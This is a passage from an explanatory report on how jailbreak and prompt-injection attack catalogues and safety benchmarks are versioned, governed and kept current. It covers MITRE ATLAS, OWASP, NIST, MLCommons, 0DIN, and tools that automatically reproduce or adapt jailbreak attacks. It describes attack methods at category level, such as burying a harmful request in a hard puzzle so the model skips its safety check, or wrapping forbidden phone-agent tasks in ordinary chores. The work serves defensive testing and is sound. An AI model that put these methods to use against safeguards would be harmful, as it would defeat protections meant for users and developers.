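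The moves alone can change results. Kirsten and colleagues analysed one list of genes with both versions of that branch, keeping the annotations the same. Three terms were significant with the old version and five with the new one, but only two were significant with both. "Transcription regulator activity" dropped out after editors moved a large subcategory elsewhere, and the number of annotations counted toward it fell from about 1,150 to about 440.

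Keeping every old version of a catalogue doesn't require storing many copies. GOMMA stores each item once, with a start date and an end date, and rebuilds the version of any date t by selecting the items for which

start ≤ t < end

For example, a prompt could have the label "role play" from January 2025 to November 2026 and "fictional scenario" from then on. Anyone checking a result from March 2026 would automatically get "role play".

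### MLCommons' rule against relabelling

Maple and colleagues require that MLCommons' taxonomy accept new kinds of attack without changing the category of any prompt already labeled. The upper categories keep their meaning, and the taxonomy grows by adding new lowest-level categories. Otherwise, they argue, nobody could tell whether a trend in the results came from better models or from reclassified prompts.

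While they were designing the taxonomy, however, they sorted the whole collection again after each split or merge and logged the changes. That is reasonable for a draft, because nobody has published results under it yet. The rule may be harder to keep from now on, since MLCommons also plans to review and refine the taxonomy's structure periodically.

To apply the rule to a hypothetical case, an attack might combine a harmful request with a very hard puzzle. The model would spend so much of its reasoning on the puzzle that it never checked the request against its safety rules. This attack would probably go under "Composition & Ordering", because it depends on what else is in the prompt. If no leaf there fitted, the maintainers would add one called "puzzles".

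Suppose 12 of the old prompts, filed under a leaf for harmless framing, also contain a hard puzzle. Under the rule they stay there, while similar new prompts go under "puzzles". The framing leaf then has a narrower meaning for new prompts than for old ones, which is the kind of shift Cimino's rule about permanent meanings is supposed to prevent. Puzzle attacks would also look newer than they are.

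The maintainers could solve both problems by giving the 12 prompts a second label that applies only to the new version. The old results would keep their old labels, and people studying the history of puzzle attacks could use the second label.

If the attack fitted none of the four main branches, Maple and colleagues' design process would call for a trial branch. The maintainers would write down what is new about the attack, search for other attacks that use the same trick, add the branch and sort the whole collection again. They would keep the branch only if it explained more than the old structure did. Sorting the collection again after a release would break the rule against moving old prompts, unless the maintainers kept the old labels alongside the new ones.

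### PIAtlas's conditions for a new class

Damianakis and Psounis expect the techniques in PIAtlas to multiply, but they restrict changes to its six classes. A new class has to meet four conditions:

1. It works by changing a part of the text that no existing class covers.
2. It can't be described as a technique of an existing class without misstating how it works.
3. It appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
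4. It calls for a different kind of defense from the existing classes.

PIAtlas covers prompt injection, so this example assumes the attacker uses the puzzle to override an application's instructions. Whether the attack meets the first condition depends on why it works, which a tester could find out by replacing the puzzle with easy text of the same length. If the attack still worked, the extra text would just be burying the request, which PIAtlas already counts as obfuscation. If it worked only with a hard puzzle, none of the six classes would explain it, and it would meet the first two conditions. It would probably also meet the fourth, because one defense would be a separate safety check with its own reasoning allowance.

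But a newly discovered attack would fail the third condition. Damianakis and Psounis's rules classify a candidate as a technique if it fails either of the first two conditions, but don't cover one that meets both and lacks three sources. Until those sources appeared, annotators would label the puzzle attack as instruction manipulation, the default for a plain command. Waiting for three sources avoids creating a class for every passing novelty, but the maintainer should keep a provisional record of such attacks in the meantime.

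Damianakis and Psounis would merge two classes if models turned out to process the two parts of the text in a single decision, or if every technique in one class could be described as a technique of the other without changing how it works. The first condition is hard to test because it requires evidence about what happens inside a model, which annotators can't get by reading prompts. Damianakis and Psounis say merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, but would lose the difference between giving the model a reason to comply and changing the situation.

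Adding a class disrupts old results less in PIAtlas than in the MLCommons taxonomy. A PIAtlas template can have several labels, so annotators could add the new label to old templates where it applies without removing existing ones. In the MLCommons taxonomy, assigning an old prompt to a new leaf means removing it from its current leaf.

### Two models and two versions of the catalogue

A developer may release a new model at the same time as the maintainers release new categories. Suppose this happens with the split at the start of this section. The new model still gives in to 4 of the group of 160 prompts, but to only 8 of the group of 40, and its success rate in the untouched category is 5%. These are the averages over categories:

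| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old categories | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| New categories | 17.5% | 9.2% |

Someone who compared the old model's published 10.0% with the new model's 9.2% would see hardly any improvement, although attacks succeed about half as often against the new model under either version of the categories. The improvement is 4.5 percentage points with the old categories and 8.3 with the new ones. Neither figure is more correct, so the maintainers should publish all four averages.

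If a new release changes only the categories, a program can sort the stored verdicts into them without any new testing. If the release also adds prompts, testers have to run the previously tested models on them, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn its model.

An anchor set, a group of prompts that stays the same from one release to the next, still allows a comparison in that case. Testers run the new model on these prompts, then use the same judge to score its replies and the old model's stored replies. An anchor set can't measure how either model handles attacks newer than the set.

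The maintainers should also publish a crosswalk, a table that maps the old categories to the new ones and gives the number of prompts for each pair. After a split, anyone can convert new results into the old categories by adding them up. Old results can't be converted into the new categories from totals alone, since the old count of 20 successes doesn't show that 16 of them belong to the group of 40. After a merge, only the old results can be converted. If a revision both splits and merges the same categories, totals may not convert in either direction, in which case someone has to go back to the individual prompts.

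### Bridge studies of causes of death

In a bridge study, researchers classify the same items under the old and new versions of a taxonomy to measure the effect of the change. Government statisticians do this for causes of death. The International Classification of Diseases has a major revision about every 10 to 20 years, and each revision moves some deaths from one category to another.

The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for deaths in 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, published preliminary results of the bridge study. According to the data file's documentation from the CDC, the US public health agency, they used a large share of the death certificates filed in 1996 and coded each death under both editions. For each cause, the result is a comparability ratio:

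comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

The final ratio for influenza and pneumonia is 0.6974, according to CDC's *Comparability ratio* (2026). Suppose a region recorded 1,000 such deaths in 1998 and 700 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 697, so the new edition accounts for the whole 30% fall. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease is 1.5812, so without a correction, deaths from it would appear to rise by 58%.

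The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* applies the method to septicemia, a blood infection, using a ratio of 1.19. The adjusted number of deaths for 1998 is 379, and the actual number for 1999 was 376. Without the adjustment, deaths would have seemed to rise by 18%, from about 318. The department gives a range of 375.3 to 382.7 for the adjusted figure, but this reflects only the uncertainty in the ratio. The true margin is much wider because the number of deaths also varies by chance from year to year, but the conclusion that deaths hardly changed still holds.

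A category can change even when its ratio is close to 1. CDC describes the ratios as net effects, so if 100 deaths leave a category and 100 others enter it, the ratio is exactly 1. A crosswalk with counts for each pair of categories would show the exchange. CDC also warns against applying the national ratios to particular age, race or sex groups, because causes of death differ among groups.

That warning matters even more for jailbreaks, because each model is vulnerable to different prompts. In the split example, the group of 40 accounts for 16 of the old category's 20 successes against the old model (80%), but 8 of 12 against the new one (67%). A tester who measured this share on one model and applied it to the other would misestimate the group's successes.

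Maintainers of jailbreak catalogues seldom need ratios, though. Statisticians use them because recoding every old death certificate would take too long, but a maintainer can keep each prompt's old and new labels and group stored results by either. Ratios are useful mainly to someone who has only totals, such as a company that deleted its users' prompts for privacy.

A maintainer can also regroup old categories without looking at individual cases. CDC recalculated death rates for 1980 to 1998 using combinations of ICD-9 codes that come closer to the ICD-10 categories. This may reduce the break between those two editions, but nobody has measured its effect on the earlier break between ICD-8 and ICD-9. A maintainer who combined old categories to approximate a new one would also need to check whether this changed older breaks in the series.

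### The cost and accuracy of relabelling

Relabelling by hand is practical for a small revision. At two minutes per prompt, a person could sort the 200 prompts of a split category in less than seven hours. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model and still labelled only 8,663 templates from their collection of 444,498 attack texts. At the same rate, labelling those templates by hand would take about 290 hours, and labelling the full collection would take more than seven years of full-time work.

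Maintainers can save work by relabelling only the prompts that a change affects. Kirsten and colleagues' software lists the annotations that point to a changed term and lets the user decide what to do with each. Selective relabelling works for splits and merges, but prompts that belong in a new category could be anywhere in the catalogue. A maintainer could check a random sample of the other prompts. If none of 300 belonged in the new category, the true share would probably be below 1%, which could still be up to 100 prompts in a catalogue of 10,000.

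Errors in relabelling can change the results as much as the revision does. Suppose the annotators in the split example put 10% of each group's prompts in the wrong group, regardless of whether the prompts succeed. The group of 40 loses 4 prompts and gains 16 from the group of 160, most of which fail. Its measured success rate falls from 40% to about 28%, and the average over categories falls from 17.5% to 14.0%. Small categories are distorted most because prompts mislabelled from large categories make up a large share of them.

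Two experts in Iyer and colleagues' study chose the same leaf only 70% of the time, which suggests that an error rate of 10% is optimistic for fine distinctions. Before splitting a category, a maintainer should have two people sort the same sample using the draft definitions. If they often disagree, a clearer definition will help more than an extra category. Maple and colleagues write down a single deciding feature for each split and give examples of what each leaf includes and excludes.

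Language models are cheaper and fairly consistent, but small changes in procedure affect their labels. Damianakis and Psounis had their model label the same 64 templates in separate runs and scored the agreement from 0 to 1, with partial credit for labels that partly matched. The score for techniques was 0.97 when the model labelled one template at a time in both runs, and 0.94 when it labelled eight at a time in one of them.

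On a sample of 300 templates, the model's technique labels scored 0.92 against Damianakis's own when partial matches earned credit, and the two chose exactly the same techniques on 56% of templates. The partial-credit score is suitable for counting how common each technique is across the catalogue, but a test that sorts prompts by their exact combination of techniques needs the stricter figure.

A bridge study that uses a language model therefore needs a control. The maintainer should run the model twice with the old categories and once with the new ones, keeping the model, the instructions and the number of prompts per request the same. The difference between the two old runs shows how much the labels vary by chance. A difference between the old and new runs can be attributed to the revision only if it is larger than that.

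### When to start again

Sometimes replacing categories is better than keeping results comparable with earlier ones. In 2026, MLCommons replaced the descriptive groups of its 2025 test with four branches based on mechanism. The old groups had made it hard for users to tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted. The change sacrificed little useful comparison, because the judge in the 2025 test made many errors that continuing the series would have carried forward.

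A break also makes sense if the dividing principle changes, for example from how attacks are delivered to how they are constructed. Nearly every old category would then correspond to several new ones, so the crosswalk couldn't convert totals. Another good reason for a break is that annotators can't agree on the old labels, because a bridge study would then mostly measure their disagreement. But tidier names are a poor reason for a break if users mainly want to know whether this year's model is safer than last year's.

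The break may need to cover only part of a catalogue. Kirsten and colleagues measured how much different parts of the NCI Thesaurus, a cancer vocabulary, changed between 2004 and 2009. The drugs and chemicals section changed heavily throughout, while the anatomy section was more or less stable from 2007. If the delivery-channel categories in a jailbreak catalogue change that fast, its maintainer could start a new series for them every year and continue the existing series for construction categories.

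Even if the new version replaces the old categories entirely, testers should run both versions side by side for one release, so that at least one set of models is scored under both. The maintainer should then freeze the old version and give the new categories new identifiers. If "C2" meant ciphers in 2025 and personas in 2027, someone would eventually treat the two as the same category and plot them as one trend.

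## Who maintains attack catalogues and how they decide

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains two of the best-known attack catalogues. ATT&CK covers intrusions into ordinary computer systems, and the newer ATLAS covers attacks on AI. OWASP ranks ten risks for applications built on language models, and NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MLCommons and 0DIN focus on jailbreaks.

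| Catalogue | Evidence behind an entry | Releases | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Use in a real intrusion | Twice a year; version 20 in October 2026 | MITRE and its sponsors |
| ATLAS | Research, a realistic demonstration or a real incident | Monthly since spring 2026 | MITRE, with help from companies |
| OWASP Top 10 | A vote of practitioners, checked against incidents | 2023, November 2024 and August 2026 | Sponsors and volunteers |
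| NIST taxonomy | Published research and expert advice | March 2025; new draft in November 2026 | US government |
| MLCommons taxonomy | Published attacks, plus some prominent ones | February 2026; benchmark 1.0 in October 2026 | Member organisations |
| 0DIN taxonomy | A study of people who attack models | No stated schedule | Mozilla launched 0DIN in 2024 |

A company can't simply merge these catalogues, because they classify attacks by different principles. Damianakis and Psounis note in *SoK: PIAtlas* that the schemes from NIST, MITRE and OWASP share little except the distinction between attacks that a user types and attacks that arrive in outside data.

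### Real intrusions or laboratory results

MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only if an attacker has used it in a real intrusion. MITRE's *Contribute* rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory results and methods that only hired testers have used. Anyone who proposes a technique has to supply public evidence and explain how the technique differs from the closest existing entries. MITRE often uses the evidence to improve an existing entry instead of creating a new one. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a slightly looser policy, in which staff also draw on research into techniques similar to those attackers already use, because attackers tend to adopt them quickly.

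A strict rule like this would keep out many of the new names researchers give to small variations on old jailbreaks. But it delays an entry until an attacker has used the technique and somebody has published the details. The delay would probably be longer for jailbreaks than for intrusions, because most evidence of a jailbreak is in an AI company's logs, and the company has little reason to publish it.

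MITRE admits attacks to ATLAS earlier and labels the strength of the evidence. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can filter the catalogue by these levels. This seems the better model for jailbreaks, since developers can prepare for an attack before criminals adopt it and can still see which attacks are in real use. However, someone has to keep the labels up to date as techniques that worked in research are shown to work on realistic systems or are used in real incidents.

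Early admission can make a catalogue grow quickly. ATLAS had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 and 140 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. If a company's tests covered 56 of the original entries, its coverage would have fallen from 50% to 40% without any change to the tests, so a coverage figure for ATLAS means little without a version number. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

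MITRE also publishes investigations of particular incidents. In February 2026, it examined attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight (MITRE, 2026). The team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and identified those the attackers relied on most. Defenders could act on these findings without waiting for new categories.

### How MITRE retires and restores techniques

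ATT&CK distinguishes three kinds of removed entry. A revoked entry has a replacement, a deprecated entry has none, and a deleted entry is no longer in the data. Most jailbreak catalogues would benefit from the same distinction, because someone who finds an old label needs to know whether to convert it to a newer one or leave it as it is.

Deprecation can also be temporary. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October record the return of "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", a technique for attacking phones that last appeared in version 11. That version was current until October 2022, so the entry was out of use for four years. Jailbreak families can return too, as persuasion seems to have done with Fable 5.1, and a maintainer who had deleted the old record would have to start its history again.

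MITRE made a larger change in April 2026, when it split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) refer to an explanation MITRE published in March and to guidance for moving to the new tactics. Each release comes with one list of changes for people to read and another for programs. MITRE's *Version History* lists preserved copies of the website back to version 3, from October 2018, so anyone can look up what a category meant at any time since then.

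MITRE makes the final decisions on ATT&CK. In February 2026, it announced an advisory council of 12 people (MITRE, 2026). Six work for companies that sell security products, two work for MITRE, and the others come from a bank, a hospital company, a university and the US government's cybersecurity agency. MITRE calls the council independent, but it can only give advice, which limits the power of both its vendor members and anyone who thinks MITRE has made a mistake.

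### What changed in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP is more open to outsiders. Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone can propose a change to its generative AI project, and members can treat a proposal as accepted if nobody objects during a waiting period of at least 72 hours. Larger decisions need a vote, in which everybody can give an opinion but only the board, the core management team and the leaders of individual initiatives have binding votes. The board and the core team elect the board, so ordinary contributors have no vote on who runs the project.

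The ranking of the ten risks comes mainly from a survey of practitioners. For the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. These are the results:

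| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 (as "system prompt leakage") | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

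"Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. It rose three places on the list. Invicti calls this the biggest rise, but "unbounded consumption", which includes attacks that run up the owner's bill, rose four places.

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so "LLM03" meant supply chain problems in 2025 and excessive agency in 2026. This breaks Cimino's rule against reusing codes. The full code, such as "LLM03:2026", avoids the ambiguity by including the year, but a company that stored only "LLM03" in its test records can no longer tell which risk it tested.

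The renamed category is also broader. "System prompt leakage" covered an application's standing instructions, while "hidden context exposure" also covers descriptions of tools, retrieved documents and anything else in the model's input that the user doesn't see. If a company records more cases in 2027 than in 2025, some of the increase could come from the new definition.

OWASP removed nothing from the list in 2026. The 2025 edition had removed "model theft", according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The 2026 edition still partly covers it under unbounded consumption, which includes copying a model by querying it heavily. OWASP's website still offers the earlier editions, but readers have to compare them to discover this change.

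### Checking a vote against incidents

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but OWASP could defend any popular entry against contrary evidence in the same way. The databases may also miss injections because many of them exist to record software flaws, and a single web page that tricks an assistant may not count as one.

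OWASP could test its explanation by comparing companies with strong and weak defenses. If defenses explain the low count of injections, injections should make up a much larger share of incidents at the companies with weak defenses.

The published weights don't let an outsider reproduce the ranking either. Suppose OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its score would be at least

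0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure seems to have come second on both, which would give it a score of 2 and first place overall. It finished second overall, so OWASP must have combined the data in some other way, perhaps by using vote shares instead of ranks. Anyone auditing the list would need the votes, the classified incidents and the exact formula.

Misinformation shows the opposite disagreement, ranking near the bottom in the practitioners' vote and near the top by recorded incidents. It rose only two places because the vote has three times the weight. Giving the vote more weight is defensible with a single year of data, and practitioners can react to a new danger before anyone has recorded an incident. But they can also keep worrying about the dangers they already know. Publishing both rankings next to the combined one would let readers choose which to trust.

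OWASP's list is too coarse to guide jailbreak testing. Its first entry, prompt injection, covers most jailbreaks, so role play and ciphers fall into the same category.

### NIST's new draft

NIST published the last full edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, in March 2025. In November 2026 it published a draft with the same title and a new number, SP 2400-102. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, so that other documents can cite a particular attack.

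NIST drew its evidence from a literature review, conversations with experts and research by its own specialists, according to its announcement (NIST, 2026). Anyone can comment on the draft until December 18, 2026. A comment period lets outsiders find mistakes before other organisations build on the taxonomy, which matters here because NIST intends it as a basis for future standards. It also adds to the delay, since the draft came 20 months after the 2025 edition and several generations of models were released and replaced in that time.

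### MLCommons' rule for prominent attacks

MLCommons began with a systematic literature search by Maple and colleagues, which covered Google Scholar, arXiv, two other research databases and public lists of jailbreaks. They screened the results using written criteria, keeping reusable kinds of attack and excluding one-off prompts. They also sorted the attacks into three tiers. Only the first tier counts toward the benchmark's reported results, and the other two are for wider research.

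MLCommons has a separate rule for prominent attacks, which lets its security group admit one because of press coverage, rapid uptake by practitioners, or interest from standards bodies. The group can therefore update the benchmark faster than a literature review would allow, and test whether models resist attacks that customers have just read about and are likely to ask about.

The three grounds aren't equally good evidence. Rapid uptake by practitioners at least suggests that people find the attack useful. Press coverage favours attacks that are easy to explain, so getting a chatbot to play a forbidden persona is more likely to be covered than a trick with invisible text characters. It also favours companies that give their discoveries memorable names and issue press releases. Interest from standards bodies can be circular evidence if those bodies take their examples from well-known benchmarks.

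Maple and colleagues' warning about familiar jailbreaks also applies to this rule, which could bias the results in either direction. An attack that has just made headlines may still work on most models, so adding it would make them look worse. A few months later, developers will probably have trained against it, so keeping it in the test would shrink the average drop in the safe rate and make the models look better.

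MLCommons could keep the speed and limit the bias by recording why it admitted each attack and publishing the score with and without the prominent attacks. It could also put those attacks in a lower tier until someone has measured how well they work.

The release schedule has been less certain than the rules. In its Q&A about version 0.5, MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 and update it regularly after that, but version 1.0 came out in October. A half-year delay is normal for a volunteer project, but a company that had planned its tests around the release would have had to use an old version until then.

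### A taxonomy attached to a bounty

0DIN buys jailbreaks from researchers, so it doesn't depend on what academics publish. Its *Jailbreak Taxonomy* divides attacks into categories, strategies and techniques, a structure taken from *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a study of why and how people attack language models. In early 2025 the taxonomy's web page gave no version number, no rule for adding or retiring a technique, and no name for whoever makes those decisions.

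0DIN has one large advantage over a committee because it reruns old jailbreaks on new models and can see which techniques still work. But people who sell jailbreaks look for the kinds that earn the most. If 0DIN raised its price for one kind, researchers would probably send more of it, and someone counting submissions might mistake the increase for a change in what attackers do.

### What vendors bring

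Security companies contribute to nearly all of these catalogues, partly because they see attacks that nobody else does. AI developers have even better data. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to find out how well existing security frameworks described them (Davison, 2026, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*). Universities don't have this data, so they couldn't have done the study and can't easily check it.

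Companies that contribute to a catalogue benefit when it highlights a problem they sell a solution for. MITRE developed its September 2025 additions to ATLAS with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Of the 15 new techniques, 11 have "AI Agent" in their names. In the same release, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

The additions may still have been right. Iyer and colleagues also found a growing share of attacks aimed at hijacking tools and systems, although their study came from one security company and the papers it used were collected by another. A better check would be whether the new techniques later move from "feasible" or "demonstrated" to "realized". If most of the agent techniques move within a couple of years, Zenity spotted a real trend early.

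OWASP has accepted sponsors for its list since 2024, when it said their money would help it provide "open and neutral resources" (OWASP, 2024). In September 2026, it announced four more sponsors, all companies, along with a directory of AI security products (OWASP, 2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. None of this is evidence that a sponsor bought a higher rank for a risk, and OWASP's governance rules give sponsors no votes of their own. But sponsors' employees can take part in the survey, so OWASP could publish how the ranking changes without their votes.

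MLCommons has a different conflict of interest, because some of its contributors work for companies whose models a jailbreak benchmark might test. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA helped write its taxonomy, along with academics and staff of a Singaporean government agency. A model developer gains if its model looks safe, whereas a security vendor gains if attacks look dangerous. Involving both may help, provided neither can decide alone which attacks count.

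### How much to publish

MITRE offers ATT&CK free to everyone, and OWASP publishes its documents under a licence that lets others copy and adapt them. Supporters of open lists argue that defenders need a shared vocabulary and small companies can't afford to collect attacks themselves. Open examples also let outsiders find labelling errors.

Attackers can read these catalogues too, and how much they learn depends on which attacks a catalogue accepts. ATT&CK describes techniques that attackers have already used and someone has publicly reported, so other attackers learn little from it. A catalogue that accepts laboratory attacks could bring a new method to the attention of people who don't read research papers. The harm also depends on how much detail an entry gives. For example, "asking for the harmful text in a rare language" describes a category without providing a working prompt.

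MLCommons publishes its categories but keeps the exact attack strings secret to avoid helping attackers and to protect the benchmark. This is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders can't check whether a secret prompt belongs in its category. An independent auditor could label a random sample of the prompts and publish how often its labels matched MLCommons's.

For a newly discovered attack, when to publish matters more than how much detail to include. Security researchers often tell the developer first and publish once there is a fix, and MLCommons planned to strengthen its procedure for this in version 1.0. This practice works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. Fixing a jailbreak may require the developer to train a new model, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep the vulnerable version.

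### When the money or the volunteers run out

OWASP requires every proposal for a new initiative to include a version that costs nothing. That protects the project from a shortage of money but makes it depend on people's spare time. The board can retire an initiative if its leader resigns and nobody takes over, or if the work stops. The licence would let another group continue from the last edition, but it would still have to persuade companies to use its version.

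A catalogue with paid staff can still lose its funding. MITRE runs the CVE list, which gives every publicly reported software flaw its own identifier so that companies know they are discussing the same one. On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the list's board that the US government contract funding the list would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract for 11 months just in time. Some board members announced a nonprofit foundation so that the list would no longer depend on a single government.

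If the CVE list had stopped, the old identifiers would still have worked, but new flaws could have received several competing names or none. Jailbreak researchers already have a similar problem, since GCG alone has 29 names in the literature. Other catalogues could also have been affected. OWASP took its incidents from public vulnerability databases, many of which use CVE identifiers, so a gap in the list could have looked like a fall in the number of incidents.

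More sponsors would make a catalogue less vulnerable to one budget decision, but they would also bring more commercial interests. Government money kept CVE running for about 25 years before the scare, so depending on one funder isn't always the worse choice. A maintainer can prepare for either kind of failure by publishing complete data with each release, using a licence that allows copying, and naming an organisation to take over the identifiers so that two successors don't give the same code to different attacks.

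### Legal requirements for current tests

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring up-to-date jailbreak tests. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which the developer must document.

A developer that tested a 2026 model only on jailbreaks from 2023 would struggle to argue that its testing reflected the state of the art. But the article names no catalogue and sets no interval for replacing old attacks. "Standardised" and "state of the art" can also conflict, because attackers develop new methods while a standard is still being agreed. A developer could cite a recognised benchmark that was a year old, and a regulator could reply that newer attacks were common knowledge.

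The EU's code of practice for these models is more specific about timing. Companies can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. That deadline applies to the report, so a company could meet it while still using an old set of attacks.

The catalogues create no legal duty to test. OWASP's list is advice, and NIST describes its taxonomy as material for future standards and guides. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof gives regulators a reason to ask for current tests, but companies are not required to act on it.

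A customer could fill part of the gap with a contract that requires the developer to name which catalogue version it used, test against every attack added to the catalogue more than 90 days earlier, and list any it left out. This would give the customer something definite to check, which the phrase "state of the art" doesn't.

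## Keeping the test prompts current

A catalogue with up-to-date categories can still make a poor test if its prompts are old. Maintainers therefore have to replace the prompts as well as revise the categories.

Test prompts need updating more often than categories do. Iyer and colleagues found almost no published attack that needed a new category, whereas a prompt can stop working as soon as a developer trains against it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) updates a 2024 safety test whose categories are kinds of harm, taken from government and company policies. The update added 21 categories to the existing 314, an increase of 7%, but replaced every old prompt.

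Security researchers have failed to keep test data current before. According to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), researchers kept using certain collections of network intrusions for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. The paper dates those collections to the early 1990s, but the study it cites is about a set from 1999. Either way, a detector could score well on the old attacks for years, and its score would be little evidence of how well it detected current ones.

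### Turning papers into tests

To add a newly published attack to a test, an engineer usually has to read the paper and write the code, which can take weeks or months. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, February 2026, revised July 2026) describes a system in which software agents do this work. One agent reads the paper, and the original code if there is any, and writes a plan. A second agent writes the program, and a third compares it with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. The system then runs the attack on the same model and requests as the original paper and compares the success rates.

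Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, in an average of 28.2 minutes each. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average understates the errors because those in opposite directions cancel out. For example, one attack went from a published 68% to 88% and another from 72% to 56%, so their average error is only +2 points, although the average size of the two errors is 18. Ignoring the signs, the average gap across all 30 attacks was 5.7 points (the rates in the paper's table give 5.9).

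The +0.26 is also higher because repairs were one-sided. If a copy fell more than 10 points short, another agent tried to fix it, but nobody tried to fix copies that scored too high. By Fang and colleagues' figures, this raised the overall average by about 1.7 points. An average gap of 5.7 points is still good for half an hour's work, and it is small enough that one can tell a strong attack from a weak one.

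A faithful copy of an old attack can still be useless as a test. A copy of one tree-search attack succeeded on 86% of requests against GPT-4o, fairly close to the published 94%, but never succeeded against the newer GPT-5.1. The GPT-4o result shows that the copy works as the inventors described. Only running it on current models can show whether the attack is still effective.

The system also leaves out much of the field. Fang and colleagues included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two established sets of harmful requests, so that they could compare their results with published figures. Iyer and colleagues found that these two benchmarks add nothing to HarmBench's coverage, so the system mostly adds prompts in categories that testers already cover. It can't yet handle attacks that use images or a model's internals. It also depends on good documentation. For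 five attacks, the average success rate was 86.3% when the agents could read the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper.

### Building new tasks from failures

New tests can come from papers and also from the weaknesses that earlier tests reveal, as in *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It was published in October, has 520 tasks for AI agents that operate a phone, and runs on a simulated phone with 28 apps.

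Within a release, an automated attacker revises its approach according to why the previous attempt failed. If the agent refused, the attacker surrounds the request with ordinary chores. If the agent couldn't find its way through the apps, the attacker adds directions. The definition of success stays fixed. A program compares the phone's state before and after the task and counts the attack as a success only if the forbidden result has occurred.

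Between releases, a software agent studies the failures and writes new tasks. Each new task must pass several checks, including that its scoring program reports no success on an untouched phone and success on a phone in the forbidden state. Wang and colleagues add accepted tasks to the next release and then freeze its task list. Two models tested on the same release therefore get the same tasks, though not always in the same wording.

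Adaptive attacks raised the average attack success rate across ten models from 69.6% to 85.9%. They also changed which model looked safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate at first (50.7%), but adaptive attacks raised it to 83.6%, and Kimi K3 then had the lowest at 63.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed only 49% of harmless tasks in a separate test, so it probably looked safe at first partly because it often failed to complete tasks.

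### A test with five parts

A maintainer could combine these methods in a single test:

| Part | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the models | Old prompts use up part of every run |
| Rotating hidden set | Developers fitting a model to the test | A steady supply of new prompts |
| Adaptive part | Overrating a model that resists only fixed prompts | Many more calls to the model |
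| List of untested categories | Readers assuming that the test covered everything | Staff time, and a hint to attackers |
| Retirement rule with retests | Dead prompts diluting the score, or reviving unnoticed | A small extra test at each release |

Suppose the maintainer can run 1,000 requests per model. The maintainer first chooses an anchor set of perhaps 300 prompts, spread over all the categories, and leaves it unchanged. Abdelnabi and colleagues similarly recommend combining stable tasks for comparison over time with live tasks for current threats. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes a version of this approach. Amazon kept adding to its internal safety tests as its testers found weaknesses, while checking that new models didn't get worse on known risks.

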